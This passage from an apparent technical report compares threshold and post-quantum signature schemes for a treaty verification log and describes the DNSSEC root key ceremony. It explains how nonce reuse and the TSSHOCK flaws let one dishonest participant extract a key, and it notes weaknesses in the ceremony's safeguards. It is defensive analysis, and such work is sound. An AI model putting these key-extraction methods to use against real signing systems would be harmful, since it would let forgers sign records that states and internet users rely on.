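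Backups should therefore contain the key share but no nonces. After being restored from a backup, the machine should discard all its old commitments and make new ones before signing. The same danger arises if a state runs a standby copy of its signing machine, because both machines might use the same stored nonces.

A machine can also reuse a nonce when no backup is involved. If two requests arrive at almost the same moment and the machine marks the nonce as used only after answering the first, it may answer the second with the same nonce. *TALUS* (2026), a threshold version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, requires each signer to mark the nonce as used in a single indivisible step before releasing its answer. That rule makes sense for FROST as well. Connolly and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could track used commitments as an extra precaution, but this doesn't help if the coordinator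 is the attacker.

A FROST holder cannot safely calculate nonces as ordinary Ed25519 signers do, by hashing secret data with the message, even though this would avoid storing random nonces. The holder would then use the same pair of nonces whenever it signed the same checkpoint. A dishonest coordinator could ask it to sign one checkpoint three times, with different commitments from the other holders each time. The binding factor and the challenge would change with each request, and the three answers would reveal the holder's share.

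*Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* describes a way around this in its own setting. Several members hold copies of the same secret numbers, much as in the simple key generation method described earlier, and calculate the nonce from them. The group gets the same nonce whichever members sign, but it still has to ensure that different messages never share a nonce.

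### BLS, RSA and ECDSA

Some other signature schemes avoid nonces altogether. In a BLS signature, the signer turns the message into a point H(m) on an elliptic curve and raises it to the power of the private key. Each holder of a share can do the same with its share:

σᵢ = H(m)^sᵢ.

The combiner raises each partial signature to the power of its Lagrange weight and multiplies the results. With shares 59 and 93, the exponent is 52 × 59 + 50 × 93, which is 42 modulo the group order. The product is therefore H(m)⁴², the same signature that the whole key would have produced. Boldyreva published this threshold version in 2003. The verifier checks the signature with a pairing, an operation on certain curves that can confirm that the signature and the public key have the same exponent without revealing it.

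Each holder sends one message and doesn't need to know who else is signing. The combiner can check each partial signature as it arrives and use the first t valid ones. A silent or dishonest holder doesn't force a restart, so ROAST is unnecessary. Restoring a backup can't cause nonce reuse. These are advantages for a log whose signers may be absent without warning.

The drawback is that threshold BLS is outside NIST's standards, according to *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026), which lists the schemes in the first round of previews for NIST's threshold call. Signatures from the threshold EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519), RSA and ECDSA schemes in that round can be checked with standard verification. A government that had approved only standard algorithms would have to approve BLS specially before it could check a checkpoint.

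Threshold RSA also needs just one message from each holder, because an RSA signature is likewise the hashed message raised to a secret power. Software to verify RSA signatures is available almost everywhere. But an RSA key includes a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can sign alone. Unless they use a trusted dealer, the states would have to create that number jointly without any of them learning the primes, which is much harder than adding up random numbers as in the last section. The signatures are also larger, at 384 bytes for a 3,072-bit key.

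ECDSA, the elliptic-curve successor to DSA, has wide support too, but it is awkward to share. Its formula divides by the nonce and so requires the holders to multiply two numbers that they have split between them. If two holders have k₁ and k₂, which add up to one secret, and x₁ and x₂, which add up to another, the product is

(k₁ + k₂)(x₁ + x₂) = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k₁x₂ + k₂x₁.

Each holder can calculate one of the first two terms alone. The last two terms each combine a secret from both holders, who have to calculate them without revealing either secret. Many protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each encrypted number takes 512 bytes with a 2,048-bit key. The holders also have to exchange proofs that they followed the protocol.

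| | FROST with Ed25519 | BLS | RSA | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of messages | Two, or one if the holders sent commitments earlier | One | One | Usually three or more, mostly possible in advance |
| Data each holder sends | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | About 384 bytes, plus a proof | Typically several kilobytes |
| Finished signature | 64 bytes | 48 bytes | 384 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Verifier's software | Ordinary Ed25519 | BLS, outside NIST's standards | Ordinary RSA | Ordinary ECDSA |
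| If one chosen holder goes silent | New session | Use another holder's answer | Use another holder's answer | New session |

(The BLS sizes are for a common curve, BLS12-381, with the smaller of its two signature formats.)

Speed is unlikely to decide the choice of scheme, because dropping from two rounds to one would save about 0.15 seconds per checkpoint on the link in Ruffing's tests. The simplest option for a treaty log is probably FROST with Ed25519, run under ROAST, because any state can verify the signature with ordinary software. BLS would be a better choice if the treaty body supplied verification software anyway.

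States will have to wait for official guidance. Brandão gives 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions to NIST and expects a report in about 2027. NIST lists its own notes on threshold EdDSA and Schnorr signatures as a draft from 2022. A large quantum computer could break all four schemes, so the states may prefer a post-quantum scheme.

### Flaws that audits missed

Companies that hold cryptocurrency have used threshold ECDSA for years because Bitcoin and many other currencies accept ECDSA signatures. In October 2022, the security company Verichains began surveying the software these companies used. It found that most implementations of three well-known protocols let an attacker extract the key, even though the code had gone through several security audits. Verichains called the attacks TSSHOCK.

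According to Verichains, a single malicious participant could recover the whole private key in one or two signing sessions that looked normal to the other participants. In a treaty log with a 4-of-5 rule, one state could take part in signing a routine checkpoint and then be able to sign everything alone. Verichains sells security services, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but it built working attacks. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, presents the survey and the attacks in technical detail.

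In a talk at a 2023 NIST workshop, other researchers described four more attacks of this kind, in which one participant could extract the key from various threshold ECDSA protocols and implementations. The attacks needed about a million signatures, 256, 16 and one, respectively. At one checkpoint an hour, a million signatures would take 114 years, but 256 would take 11 days and 16 would take 16 hours. The speakers also supplied working code and discussed the pitfalls of using Paillier encryption in shared signing.

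Threshold ECDSA depends on many proofs that the participants' encrypted numbers have the right form. If a program fails to check one of these proofs correctly, a dishonest participant can send a specially chosen number and learn something about the others' shares from their responses. Honest participants never send such numbers, so the software can pass every ordinary test and run for years without failing.

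Auditors of a treaty log's software should therefore act as a dishonest state. For each check the protocol requires, they should send a message that ought to fail it and confirm that the program stops. They should also compare the code with the exact version of the protocol that has a security proof, since a program based on the January 2020 draft of FROST would produce valid signatures and still be open to forgery. The sample inputs and outputs in RFC 9591 help states that write their own programs make them work together, but the samples show honest participants, so a program can reproduce all of them and still lack an essential check.

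FROST needs neither Paillier encryption nor the proofs that go with it, so auditors have less to examine. Its simple, published messages also make it practical for each state to write its own signing program, as each state should for key generation.

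## Post-quantum signatures and the choice of algorithm

An inspector in 2045 may need to know what a state declared in 2028. The evidence would be an old checkpoint, which proves little if somebody could have forged its signature since then. A large quantum computer could forge FROST, BLS, RSA and ECDSA signatures by calculating the private key from the public key.

Splitting a signing key doesn't protect it from a forger whose quantum computer can break the signature algorithm. The forger doesn't need any shares, so a 5-of-5 key is as easy to break as a key that one state holds alone.

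NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, according to Brandão and Peralta. It has since finished its transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which lists the standards that products will have to abandon and their replacements.

### What a forger could do with an old key

The log's Merkle tree would remain secure against quantum computers, because nobody knows of a practical quantum attack on the standard hash functions. Every checkpoint covers the log's whole history, so if the states switch to a new signature algorithm before anyone breaks the old one, the first checkpoint signed with the new algorithm protects all earlier entries too. A consistency proof connects that checkpoint to any old one that a state has kept.

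Even after a well-timed switch, a forger who later broke the old key could produce a second checkpoint dated 2028 and accuse the holders of signing two histories. Holders who really had signed two histories could dismiss the evidence as a recent forgery. And if somebody secretly broke the old algorithm before the switch, they could forge current checkpoints too. Using a post-quantum signature from the first checkpoint would be safer.

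The obvious candidate for a post-quantum signature algorithm is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is easy for a single signer to use but hard for several holders of key shares to use together.

### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

ML-DSA looks a lot like a Schnorr signature. The private key consists of two lists of small numbers, s and e. The public key is a table of random-looking numbers, A, together with

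t = A × s + e,

where all the arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. Leaving out some compression, signing works as follows.

1. The signer picks a random list of fairly small numbers, y, as the nonce and computes w = A × y.
2. It keeps only the leading digits of w and hashes them with the message to get the challenge c.
3. It computes z = y + c × s.
4. It checks that every number in z is within a fixed limit, and makes a similar check involving e. If either check fails, it throws the attempt away and starts again.

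The verifier computes A × z − c × t, which equals w − c × e. Because c × e is small, the result has the same leading digits as w, and the verifier can recompute the challenge. The verifier also checks that z is short, meaning all its numbers are small. Without that check, anyone could pick w, compute c and solve the equation for z with ordinary algebra. That solution would almost certainly contain large numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find a short one.

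The fourth step protects the key. Suppose s is a single number between −2 and 2, the nonce is between −10 and 10, and the challenge is 1. If the signer released z = 12, everyone would know that the nonce was 10 and the secret was 2. So the signer releases z only if it is between −8 and 8. Each of those 17 values is equally likely whatever the secret is, so releasing z reveals nothing about the secret. Of the 21 possible nonces, 17 give an acceptable z, so 81% of attempts succeed. A signature in ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, contains 1,024 such numbers, and all of them must pass. Brandão and Peralta report an average of 4.25 attempts per signature.

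FROST doesn't have this problem because it uses modular arithmetic and its nonce can be any number up to the modulus. Every partial signature is therefore equally likely, so none has to be rejected.

If four holders sign together and the verifier's limit is still 8, each partial signature must stay between −2 and 2, because the four are added together. With a share between −2 and 2 and a nonce between −4 and 4, each holder produces an acceptable partial signature 5 times in 9, so all four succeed together only 9.5% of the time. Shamir's method is worse because its shares and weights can be any size up to the modulus, and multiplying them gives partial signatures that are far too long.

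Failed signing attempts cause another difficulty. A single signer deletes them, but several holders have to exchange their commitments (their parts of w) before they can compute the challenge. When a holder finds that its result is unacceptable, the others have already seen its commitment. Nobody had proved that this was harmless for ML-DSA as NIST standardised it.

### Mithril, Quorus and Pebble

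The first practical solutions appeared in 2025. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents Mithril, which replaces Shamir's method with the copying arrangement described earlier for a 4-of-5 key, in which each pair of states has one secret in common and the key is the sum of all ten. In Mithril these secrets are short. When four states sign, three of them use three secrets each and the fourth uses the remaining one.

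A signing attempt takes three rounds. The states publish hashes of their commitments (the same precaution as in key generation), then the commitments themselves, then their partial signatures. Each commitment includes extra random noise, which makes it safe to reveal even if the attempt fails.

Mithril makes signing attempts more likely to succeed by changing the shape of the limit. Ordinary ML-DSA limits each number in z separately, which confines z to a high-dimensional cube. Mithril instead limits the overall length of each partial signature, which confines it to a ball. A point in the ball rarely has any one number near the maximum, so the sum of several such points usually fits inside the verifier's cube. The states also run several attempts in parallel and send them as a batch, which succeeds at least half the time.

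Under a 4-of-5 rule, each state sends 157 kB per batch, or about 315 kB per finished signature on average. That is over 3,000 times as much as in FROST, but still trivial for a government. Celi and colleagues also timed four signers with machines in Taipei, Virginia and London, who took 0.75 seconds per batch. The finished signature passes ordinary ML-DSA verification, and the scheme is secure even if all but one of the signers are dishonest.

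The number of holders is a tighter constraint. Celi and colleagues recommend Mithril for up to six holders. Depending on the threshold, a batch can take about 6 MB per state with seven holders and about 70 MB with eight. A 5-of-7 log that signed hourly could probably handle 6 MB per state, but it couldn't add many more members.

A state that wanted to refuse to sign could also keep falsely claiming that its partial signatures had failed the test, but it couldn't do so for long. The others can see whose partial signatures are missing, and because honest batches fail at most half the time, twenty failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million.

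*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, uses general multi-party computation instead. The participants hold Shamir shares of the key and of the nonce. They reveal the leading digits of w and compute the challenge openly. They then test z against the limit while it is still split among them, and reveal it only if it passes. Here too, a little extra noise makes it safe to reveal part of a failed attempt.

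Quorus works with any number of participants, but most of them have to be honest. It is secure with five states if at most two cheat, and with seven if at most three do. A 4-of-5 rule is supposed to withstand three cheating states and a 5-of-7 rule four, so Quorus can't enforce either.

| | Mithril, 4-of-5 | Quorus, five participants | Separate ML-DSA-44 signatures, 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest states it withstands | Three | Two | Three |
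| Rounds of messages | Three per batch, six on average | 23 or 79, plus 37 or 136 beforehand | One |
| Data each state sends | About 315 kB | 1.5 MB or 0.7 MB, plus preparation | 2.4 kB |
| Size of the finished signature or signatures | 2,420 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 9,680 bytes |

(The Quorus figures are from Celi and colleagues' comparison. The version with fewer rounds sends more data.)

Pebble, a scheme from the company Silence Laboratories, is a variation on Mithril. In *Pebble*, Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) object that Mithril's security proof is complicated and relies on several heuristic steps. They draw the nonces from a bell curve, which is easier to analyse. Pebble sends at most 35% more data than Mithril to reach a 99% chance of success. The simpler analysis seems worth the extra data for a log that has to last decades, although Pebble is only a few months old and critics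 have had little time to examine its proof.

Its extension, Pebble-ADA, could help identify the signers. Each nonce has a private part and a part tied to associated data, such as a list of the signers. The signature looks like any other ML-DSA signature, but someone who has kept the second part can reveal it later to prove which list the signature was tied to. Revealing it exposes part of the nonce, so the usual security proof for ML-DSA no longer applies, and Kondi and colleagues supply a new one.

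The company wants signers to be able to prove that they took part and claim a reward. Catching cheats is harder, because four colluding states under a 4-of-5 rule could reconstruct the whole key and tie a signature to any list of signers, or to none. The treaty could stop the four from framing the fifth state by requiring the list to contain each signer's separate signature, but then the states would be making separate signatures anyway.

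Whichever scheme they choose, the states also have to protect the messages they exchange to generate the key. If they encrypt those messages with elliptic curves, an eavesdropper can record them now, decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, and assemble the ML-DSA key from the shares. The states should use post-quantum encryption for the key generation session and for any stored transcript that contains encrypted shares.

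### Hash-based signatures

Another family of post-quantum signatures relies only on hash functions. To sign a single bit in the simplest version, the signer picks two random numbers in advance and publishes their hashes, then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 such pairs, which the signer must never use for another message. NIST's standard SLH-DSA combines an enormous number of these limited-use keys into one public key, so signers don't have to keep track of which ones they have used.

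Threshold schemes such as FROST work because adding private numbers corresponds to multiplying public ones. Hash functions are designed so that the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts, so the holders would have to calculate hashes of numbers that none of them knows. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that one such calculation with SHA-3, a standard hash function, takes millions of arithmetic steps. An SLH-DSA signature requires thousands of hashes. Brandão and Peralta don't expect anyone to find an efficient general method.

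One suggestion is to share out all the one-time keys in advance. A log that signed every hour for twenty years would need 175,200 of them. With the simple scheme above, each state would have to store about 2.9 GB of shares, which is easy. But a trusted dealer would have to create the keys, or the states would have to do the computationally intensive joint hashing once for every key. A state that restored an old backup might also use a key twice, which would make forgery possible.

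None of this matters if each state signs with its own SLH-DSA key. The smallest standard signature is 7,856 bytes, so four take 31,424.

### When 9,680 bytes is a good bargain

Separate ML-DSA-44 signatures from four states take 9,680 bytes, compared with 2,420 for one threshold signature. A log that issued a checkpoint every hour would accumulate 21 MB of threshold signatures a year or 85 MB of separate ones, and any government can store the larger amount.

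In a Mithril session under a 4-of-5 rule, the four signers exchange about 1.26 MB to save each reader 7,260 bytes. Total traffic falls only if more than about 170 readers download each checkpoint. Adding signers increases the saving per reader, but the traffic among signers grows much faster.

A treaty with five or seven holders should normally use separate signatures and accept their larger size. In return, it gets a single round of messages, signatures that identify the signers, and software that many other organisations also use. A threshold signature makes more sense if the verifiers can't easily change their list of keys, as with an AI chip that has one public key built in. Separate signatures would mean updating every such chip whenever a state joined or left. A threshold signature could also suit states that want to hide who refused to sign.

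### Where NIST's call stands

In its January 2026 call for threshold schemes, NIST asked teams to present their plans before making full submissions. The first round brought 26 proposals from 23 teams (Brandão, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026). A second round in July added ten, and another 24 followed in talks on 30 September and 6, 7 and 13 October, according to NIST's project page.

Mithril, Quorus and TALUS are three proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA. The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply, so a treaty body would need to settle the licensing before adopting either. The Haystack team has proposed a threshold hash-based scheme.

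The October deadline for complete packages is no longer firm, since NIST now says it will confirm the dates only after the third round of talks. The packages must include a specification, open-source code and test results. Public analysis starts after the packages are submitted, so NIST's first report could also be late.

### The findings of late 2026

While NIST was collecting proposals, AI systems began finding weaknesses in the underlying algorithms. In July the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK at the time. Despite the attack, a team submitted a threshold version of HAWK to NIST in September.

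The next result, a quantum algorithm that Anthropic released in November, came closer to ML-DSA. It applies to some problems on module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers had assumed this structure made the lattices no easier to attack. The algorithm exploits the structure, but gains an advantage only when the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, is extremely large. The standards fix the degree at 1,024 or less. ML-DSA uses 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding more components of the same degree.

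The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November. The attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-DSA-44, so older attacks, though also infeasible, still need far less computation. But the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards.

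CIRG advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum algorithms and to use the highest security level they can. For a log, that means ML-DSA-87, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes each, or 18,508 bytes for four. The higher level also strengthens the case for separate signatures, because threshold signing requires each state to send more data. When four out of four states sign with Mithril, each sends 290 kB on average, compared with 84 kB at a lower level.

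The December announcements concerned different algorithms. On 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

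Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

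*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that neither company has named the algorithms and that the government had not named them by 7 December. The advice to switch suggests older public-key methods, perhaps elliptic curves or RSA, but that is a guess. For a treaty log, the secrecy may matter more than which algorithms are affected. The United States knows of a weakness that China may not know about, so China would have good reason to reject a log protected only by an algorithm that the United States might be able to break. China could also find such a weakness itself and keep it secret.

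### Signing with two unrelated algorithms

The usual defence is to sign each checkpoint with two algorithms and accept it only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. Brandão and Peralta note that such hybrids will remain acceptable to NIST after 2035 even if one of the two algorithms is vulnerable to quantum computers. CIRG recommends combining algorithms with different mathematical foundations.

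Ed25519 is the convenient partner for ML-DSA because FROST can already produce Ed25519 signatures. But Anthropic's lattice attack needs a quantum computer far more powerful than one that could break Ed25519, so Ed25519 would already have failed if anyone ever made that attack practical.

| What an attacker can do | Protection left with ML-DSA and Ed25519 | Protection left with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA |
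|---|---|---|
| Break elliptic curves, with or without a quantum computer | ML-DSA | Both |
| Break ML-DSA with an ordinary computer | Ed25519 | SLH-DSA |
| Break ML-DSA with a large quantum computer | None | SLH-DSA |

SLH-DSA is also the better partner because it depends only on a hash function, and the log already depends on one for its Merkle tree. If both use the same hash function, SLH-DSA adds no new mathematical assumption. One could argue that SLH-DSA is enough on its own, and that adding ML-DSA would mainly protect against a mistake in SLH-DSA's design or software.

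If four states each signed separately with both algorithms, a checkpoint would carry 41,104 bytes of signatures at the lowest security level, or 360 MB a year for an hourly log. At the highest level, with the smaller SLH-DSA option, it would carry about 138 kB, or 1.2 GB a year. Both amounts are manageable. To save space, the states could add SLH-DSA signatures only once a day, since each checkpoint covers all earlier entries. Entries added since the last SLH-DSA signature would then depend on ML-DSA alone.

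States that insisted on a threshold signature could combine Mithril with FROST and add separate SLH-DSA signatures at the same daily interval. This would save only a few kilobytes per checkpoint and take a lot of work, because they would have to run two key generation sessions and guard two sets of shares.

The verifiers need strict rules in either case. If their software accepted a checkpoint with one valid signature when the other was missing, a forger who broke the weaker algorithm could leave out the stronger signature. The signed text should therefore name both algorithms, and the treaty should specify which checkpoints must carry both signatures.

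The treaty should also say in advance how to replace an algorithm, because the next weakness may be discovered with little warning. The holders could keep reserve keys for a third algorithm and publish the public keys at the start. To switch, they would sign one checkpoint with both the old and new keys and record the change in the log, as they would a new quorum rule. They should rehearse this while all the algorithms are still sound, because once one is broken, nobody could tell a genuine announcement signed with the old key from a forged one.

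## How the DNSSEC root key ceremony works

The states will have to create, use and destroy keys in front of rivals who suspect them of cheating, whatever algorithm they choose. The best-documented model is the ceremony for the root key of the internet's domain name system. IANA, which manages the key, held 63 of these ceremonies between June 2010 and November 2026. Anyone can download the script, logs and video of recent ones.

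### The root key and the zone key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top, lists the servers for .org, .com and the other top-level domains, and the .org servers list the servers for example.org. The original design had no way to detect forged answers, so engineers added signatures in an extension called DNSSEC. The root zone contains a signed hash of .org's public key, and .org's zone contains a signed hash of example.org's. A computer that checks these signatures, called a validating resolver, needs only the root's public key in advance to verify every step below it.

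The root has two key pairs. The zone key signs the contents of the root zone. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, holds this key, replaces it every quarter, and publishes a new version of the zone every day. The root key (officially the key signing key, or KSK) signs only the list of the root's own public keys, including the current zone key. It is held by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is run by an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN.

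Having two keys allows the root key to stay offline in a safe for almost the whole year. Replacing the root key is slow because every validating resolver has to learn the new one, but replacing the zone key takes only a new signature from the root key.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone from helping to control access to both the root key-signing key and Verisign's zone-signing key. But the ceremony only certifies Verisign's key and doesn't check what Verisign later signs with it, so if Verisign signed a false entry for .org, resolvers would accept it.

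### Two facilities and four ceremonies a year

IANA alternates its key ceremonies between a facility in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. In 2026 it held ceremonies in El Segundo on 11 February and 12 August, and in Culpeper on 30 April and 12 November. Each facility has everything needed for signing, so either can take over if the other is destroyed.

Each ceremony produces the signatures for the following quarter and must take place at least 33 days before that quarter starts. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign prepares the key signing request, a file containing the quarter's public keys (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). The request divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, and the last slot is slightly longer if the quarter has more than 90 days.

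IANA signs a separate list of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next one. Verisign then publishes the nine lists in turn, and nobody has to use the root key again until the next ceremony.

### Who has to be there

Most of the people in the room work for IANA or ICANN, but 21 volunteers from the wider internet community also have a formal role. The volunteers can't be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

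| Role | How many | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least two per facility | The guard key, which is one of the two keys needed for each deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least two per facility | An access pass that works only together with an administrator's |
| First safe controller | Two per facility | The combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs |
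| Second safe controller | Two per facility | The combination of the credentials safe, which contains the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer (volunteer) | Seven per facility | The other key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's smartcard |
| Recovery share holder (volunteer) | Seven in total | A share of the key that encrypts the backups |

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people, according to the staffing list in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). They are an administrator, two internal witnesses, one controller for each safe, three crypto officers and a system administrator who deals with faulty equipment. Outside witnesses, including auditors, can also attend.

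There are fourteen crypto officers because none serves both facilities. They serve limited terms and have no contract requiring them to attend ceremonies. Staff escort them everywhere inside the building.

### Ceremony 62, 12 August 2026

The purposes of the August ceremony were to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old HSMs, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). It began at 1 p.m. in El Segundo. IANA's written procedure sets out the main steps.

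1. **Entry.** The administrator and an internal witness open the ceremony room together. Each has to pass two-factor authentication, and the access system logs them. Neither may be in the room without a second authorised person.
2. **Safes.** Inside the ceremony room is a cage containing both safes. The administrator and the witness let the safe controllers in, and each controller opens one safe. Staff take the HSM out of the equipment safe in its sealed, numbered bag.
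3. **Credentials.** Each deposit box in the other safe has two locks. The administrator turns the guard key, the crypto officer turns the officer's own key, and the officer takes out a sealed bag containing the smartcard.
4. **Computer.** The signing computer has no connection to any network, so the administrator sets its clock by hand. It runs an operating system that IANA publishes for download together with its hash.
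5. **Activation.** Three crypto officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, and the HSM is then ready to sign. Three officers must stay in the room for as long as it is active.
6. **Hash comparison.** Staff bring in Verisign's request on portable media. A representative of Verisign whom the participants know reads out the hash of the genuine request, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, and they compare it with the hash of the file they have. The procedure also allows an automatic check that links the request to the previous one.
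7. **Signing.** The software checks that the zone key has signed each list in the request, as a proof of possession. The HSM then signs the lists, and staff copy the results onto portable media for Verisign.
8. **Sealing.** Staff deactivate the HSM, preferably with the cards of officers who didn't activate it. The equipment and the cards go into new sealed bags that participants sign, and then back into the safes before anyone leaves.

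Participants spend most of the afternoon getting access to the key. According to the time stamps on the August files, the HSM's log started at 2:12 p.m. and the first signing run began at 3:01 p.m., two hours after the ceremony began. The fourth and last run began at 3:17 p.m.

IANA broadcast the ceremony live and later published recordings from three cameras. It also published the planned script, a copy annotated during the ceremony, the logs of the computer and the HSM, the log of each signing run, and a certificate for the destroyed HSMs. Anyone can check the hash of the operating system file against the published value. A match doesn't prove that the computer in the room was running that file, so outsiders still rely on the people in the room to confirm it.

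The annotated script is useful because ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. A crypto officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* called the April 2025 ceremony the first in two years of service without an exception to the script. An exception might be a card that doesn't work or a lock that sticks. The administrator consults the internal witness, decides what to do and records it. Stopping for every small fault would make the ceremony unworkable, but the record is important because an unusual step would be a good opportunity to cheat.

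### Signing for a key change and for its reversal

There were four signing runs in August because IANA was about to replace the root key for the second time since DNSSEC began at the root in 2010. The first replacement was due in October 2017 but took place in 2018, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026).

For the second, IANA created a new key in 2023 but abandoned it after the maker of its HSMs announced in April 2023 that it would stop producing them (the notice is reposted in *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*). IANA had to find other HSMs, and it had to widen its security requirements to have a choice of suppliers. It generated another key in April 2024. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) identifies the new devices as Thales Luna HSMs.

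One HSM generates the whole root key, with no distributed key generation, and someone announces the public key's hash to the witnesses. Staff then copy the key in encrypted form onto two backup devices for each facility. Staff carry the devices to the other site, and the key can't go into service until the devices arrive. If anyone loses track of a device on the way, IANA has to treat the key on it as compromised.

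IANA published the new key in the root zone alongside the old one on 11 January 2025, according to slides from DNS-OARC. Resolvers that update their trusted keys automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key, so they would have accepted it by 10 February. The old key was to keep signing until 11 October 2026, which gave operators of other resolvers twenty months to install the new one.

At Ceremony 62, IANA signed four versions of the root zone's key set for the last quarter of 2026. The logs label each version with the letter of a phase in the plan.

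| Label in the logs | What would happen in the last quarter |
|---|---|
| Forward, D to E | The new key takes over on 11 October |
| Back-out, E to D | Signing returns to the old key after the change has begun |
| Extend, D to D | The old key keeps signing, and the new one remains published |
| Back-out, C to C | The old key keeps signing, and the new one is withdrawn |

The last version, C to C, covers a withdrawal of the new key after the August ceremony. If a problem had come to light in September and IANA had withdrawn the key at once, using signatures it made in April, it would have had nothing suitable to publish in October without this version.

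The change evidently went ahead, because the forward version in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), held in November, starts from phase E. That version then moves on to phase F, in which IANA revokes the old key, a step due on 11 January 2027. IANA can still reverse the change until the revocation, so that month it also signed a version that would put the old key back into use.

Signing several versions lets the operator turn back without waiting for three volunteers to travel. But every unused version is a valid signed statement that the operator doesn't want published. In comments on ICANN's next planned key change, one critic called this "cryptographic stockpiling", and others worried that somebody could replay an old version after the root had moved on. ICANN replied in its summary of the comments, *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), that the practice was already established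 and that existing controls covered it, but took the point about replay "under advisement". Each signature is valid for only 21 days, which limits the danger.

### What the three smartcards protect

Each production HSM contains the whole root key, and the officers' cards only unlock it. The ceremony's 3-of-7 requirement is therefore an approval rule rather than a threshold signature.

The officers' smartcards stay in deposit boxes in IANA's safe, and each officer takes home a metal key to one box. Anyone who can open three of the boxes can use the cards inside, because the PIN adds little protection. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which is public, sets it to 11223344 for every smartcard.

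IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open without the officers if too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire. Staff must film the event and sign statements about it. These safeguards are procedural, and nothing physically prevents staff from drilling the boxes without filming.

IANA designed the arrangement so that, if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a dishonest group large enough to use the key would be below one in a million. The figure is easy to check for one facility with the minimum staff. The chance that at least one of two administrators is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and it is the same for the internal witnesses and for each pair of safe controllers. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%.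 Multiplying all five gives

0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million.

If the staff are prepared to drill open the safe deposit boxes, they don't need any officers, which removes the last factor from the calculation and raises the chance to about one in 11,000. Both figures are based on the assumption that people turn dishonest independently. But the staff all answer to the same management, so a single improper order could reach everyone whose help was needed.

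Drilling would be hard to hide, though. The access system logs every entry, cameras record the rooms, and the HSM and the cards are in bags with serial numbers. At the next ceremony, an officer whose box had been drilled would find a damaged or replaced lock and a bag with the wrong number. An accounting firm independent of ICANN and Verisign audits the operation every year. But IANA itself runs the cameras and keeps the logs. It would find the officers' own inspection hardest to fake, and an officer who skips a ceremony or two may not see the box for a year.

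The quorum therefore exposes misuse by the operator but can't prevent it. That may be enough for IANA, because an outsider who breaks in faces several barriers, a single corrupt employee can't reach the key, and the organisation probably wouldn't survive being caught forging the root.

A government could be harder to deter, because the seven volunteers with metal keys couldn't stop a court order. Both facilities are in the United States, and California law governs IANA's practice statement. The statement allows IANA to disclose confidential information if it believes in good faith that a legal process requires it, and private keys are the first item on the statement's list of confidential information. There is no sign that a court has ever asked for the root key, and the HSMs are built not to release it unencrypted.

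### The seven recovery shares

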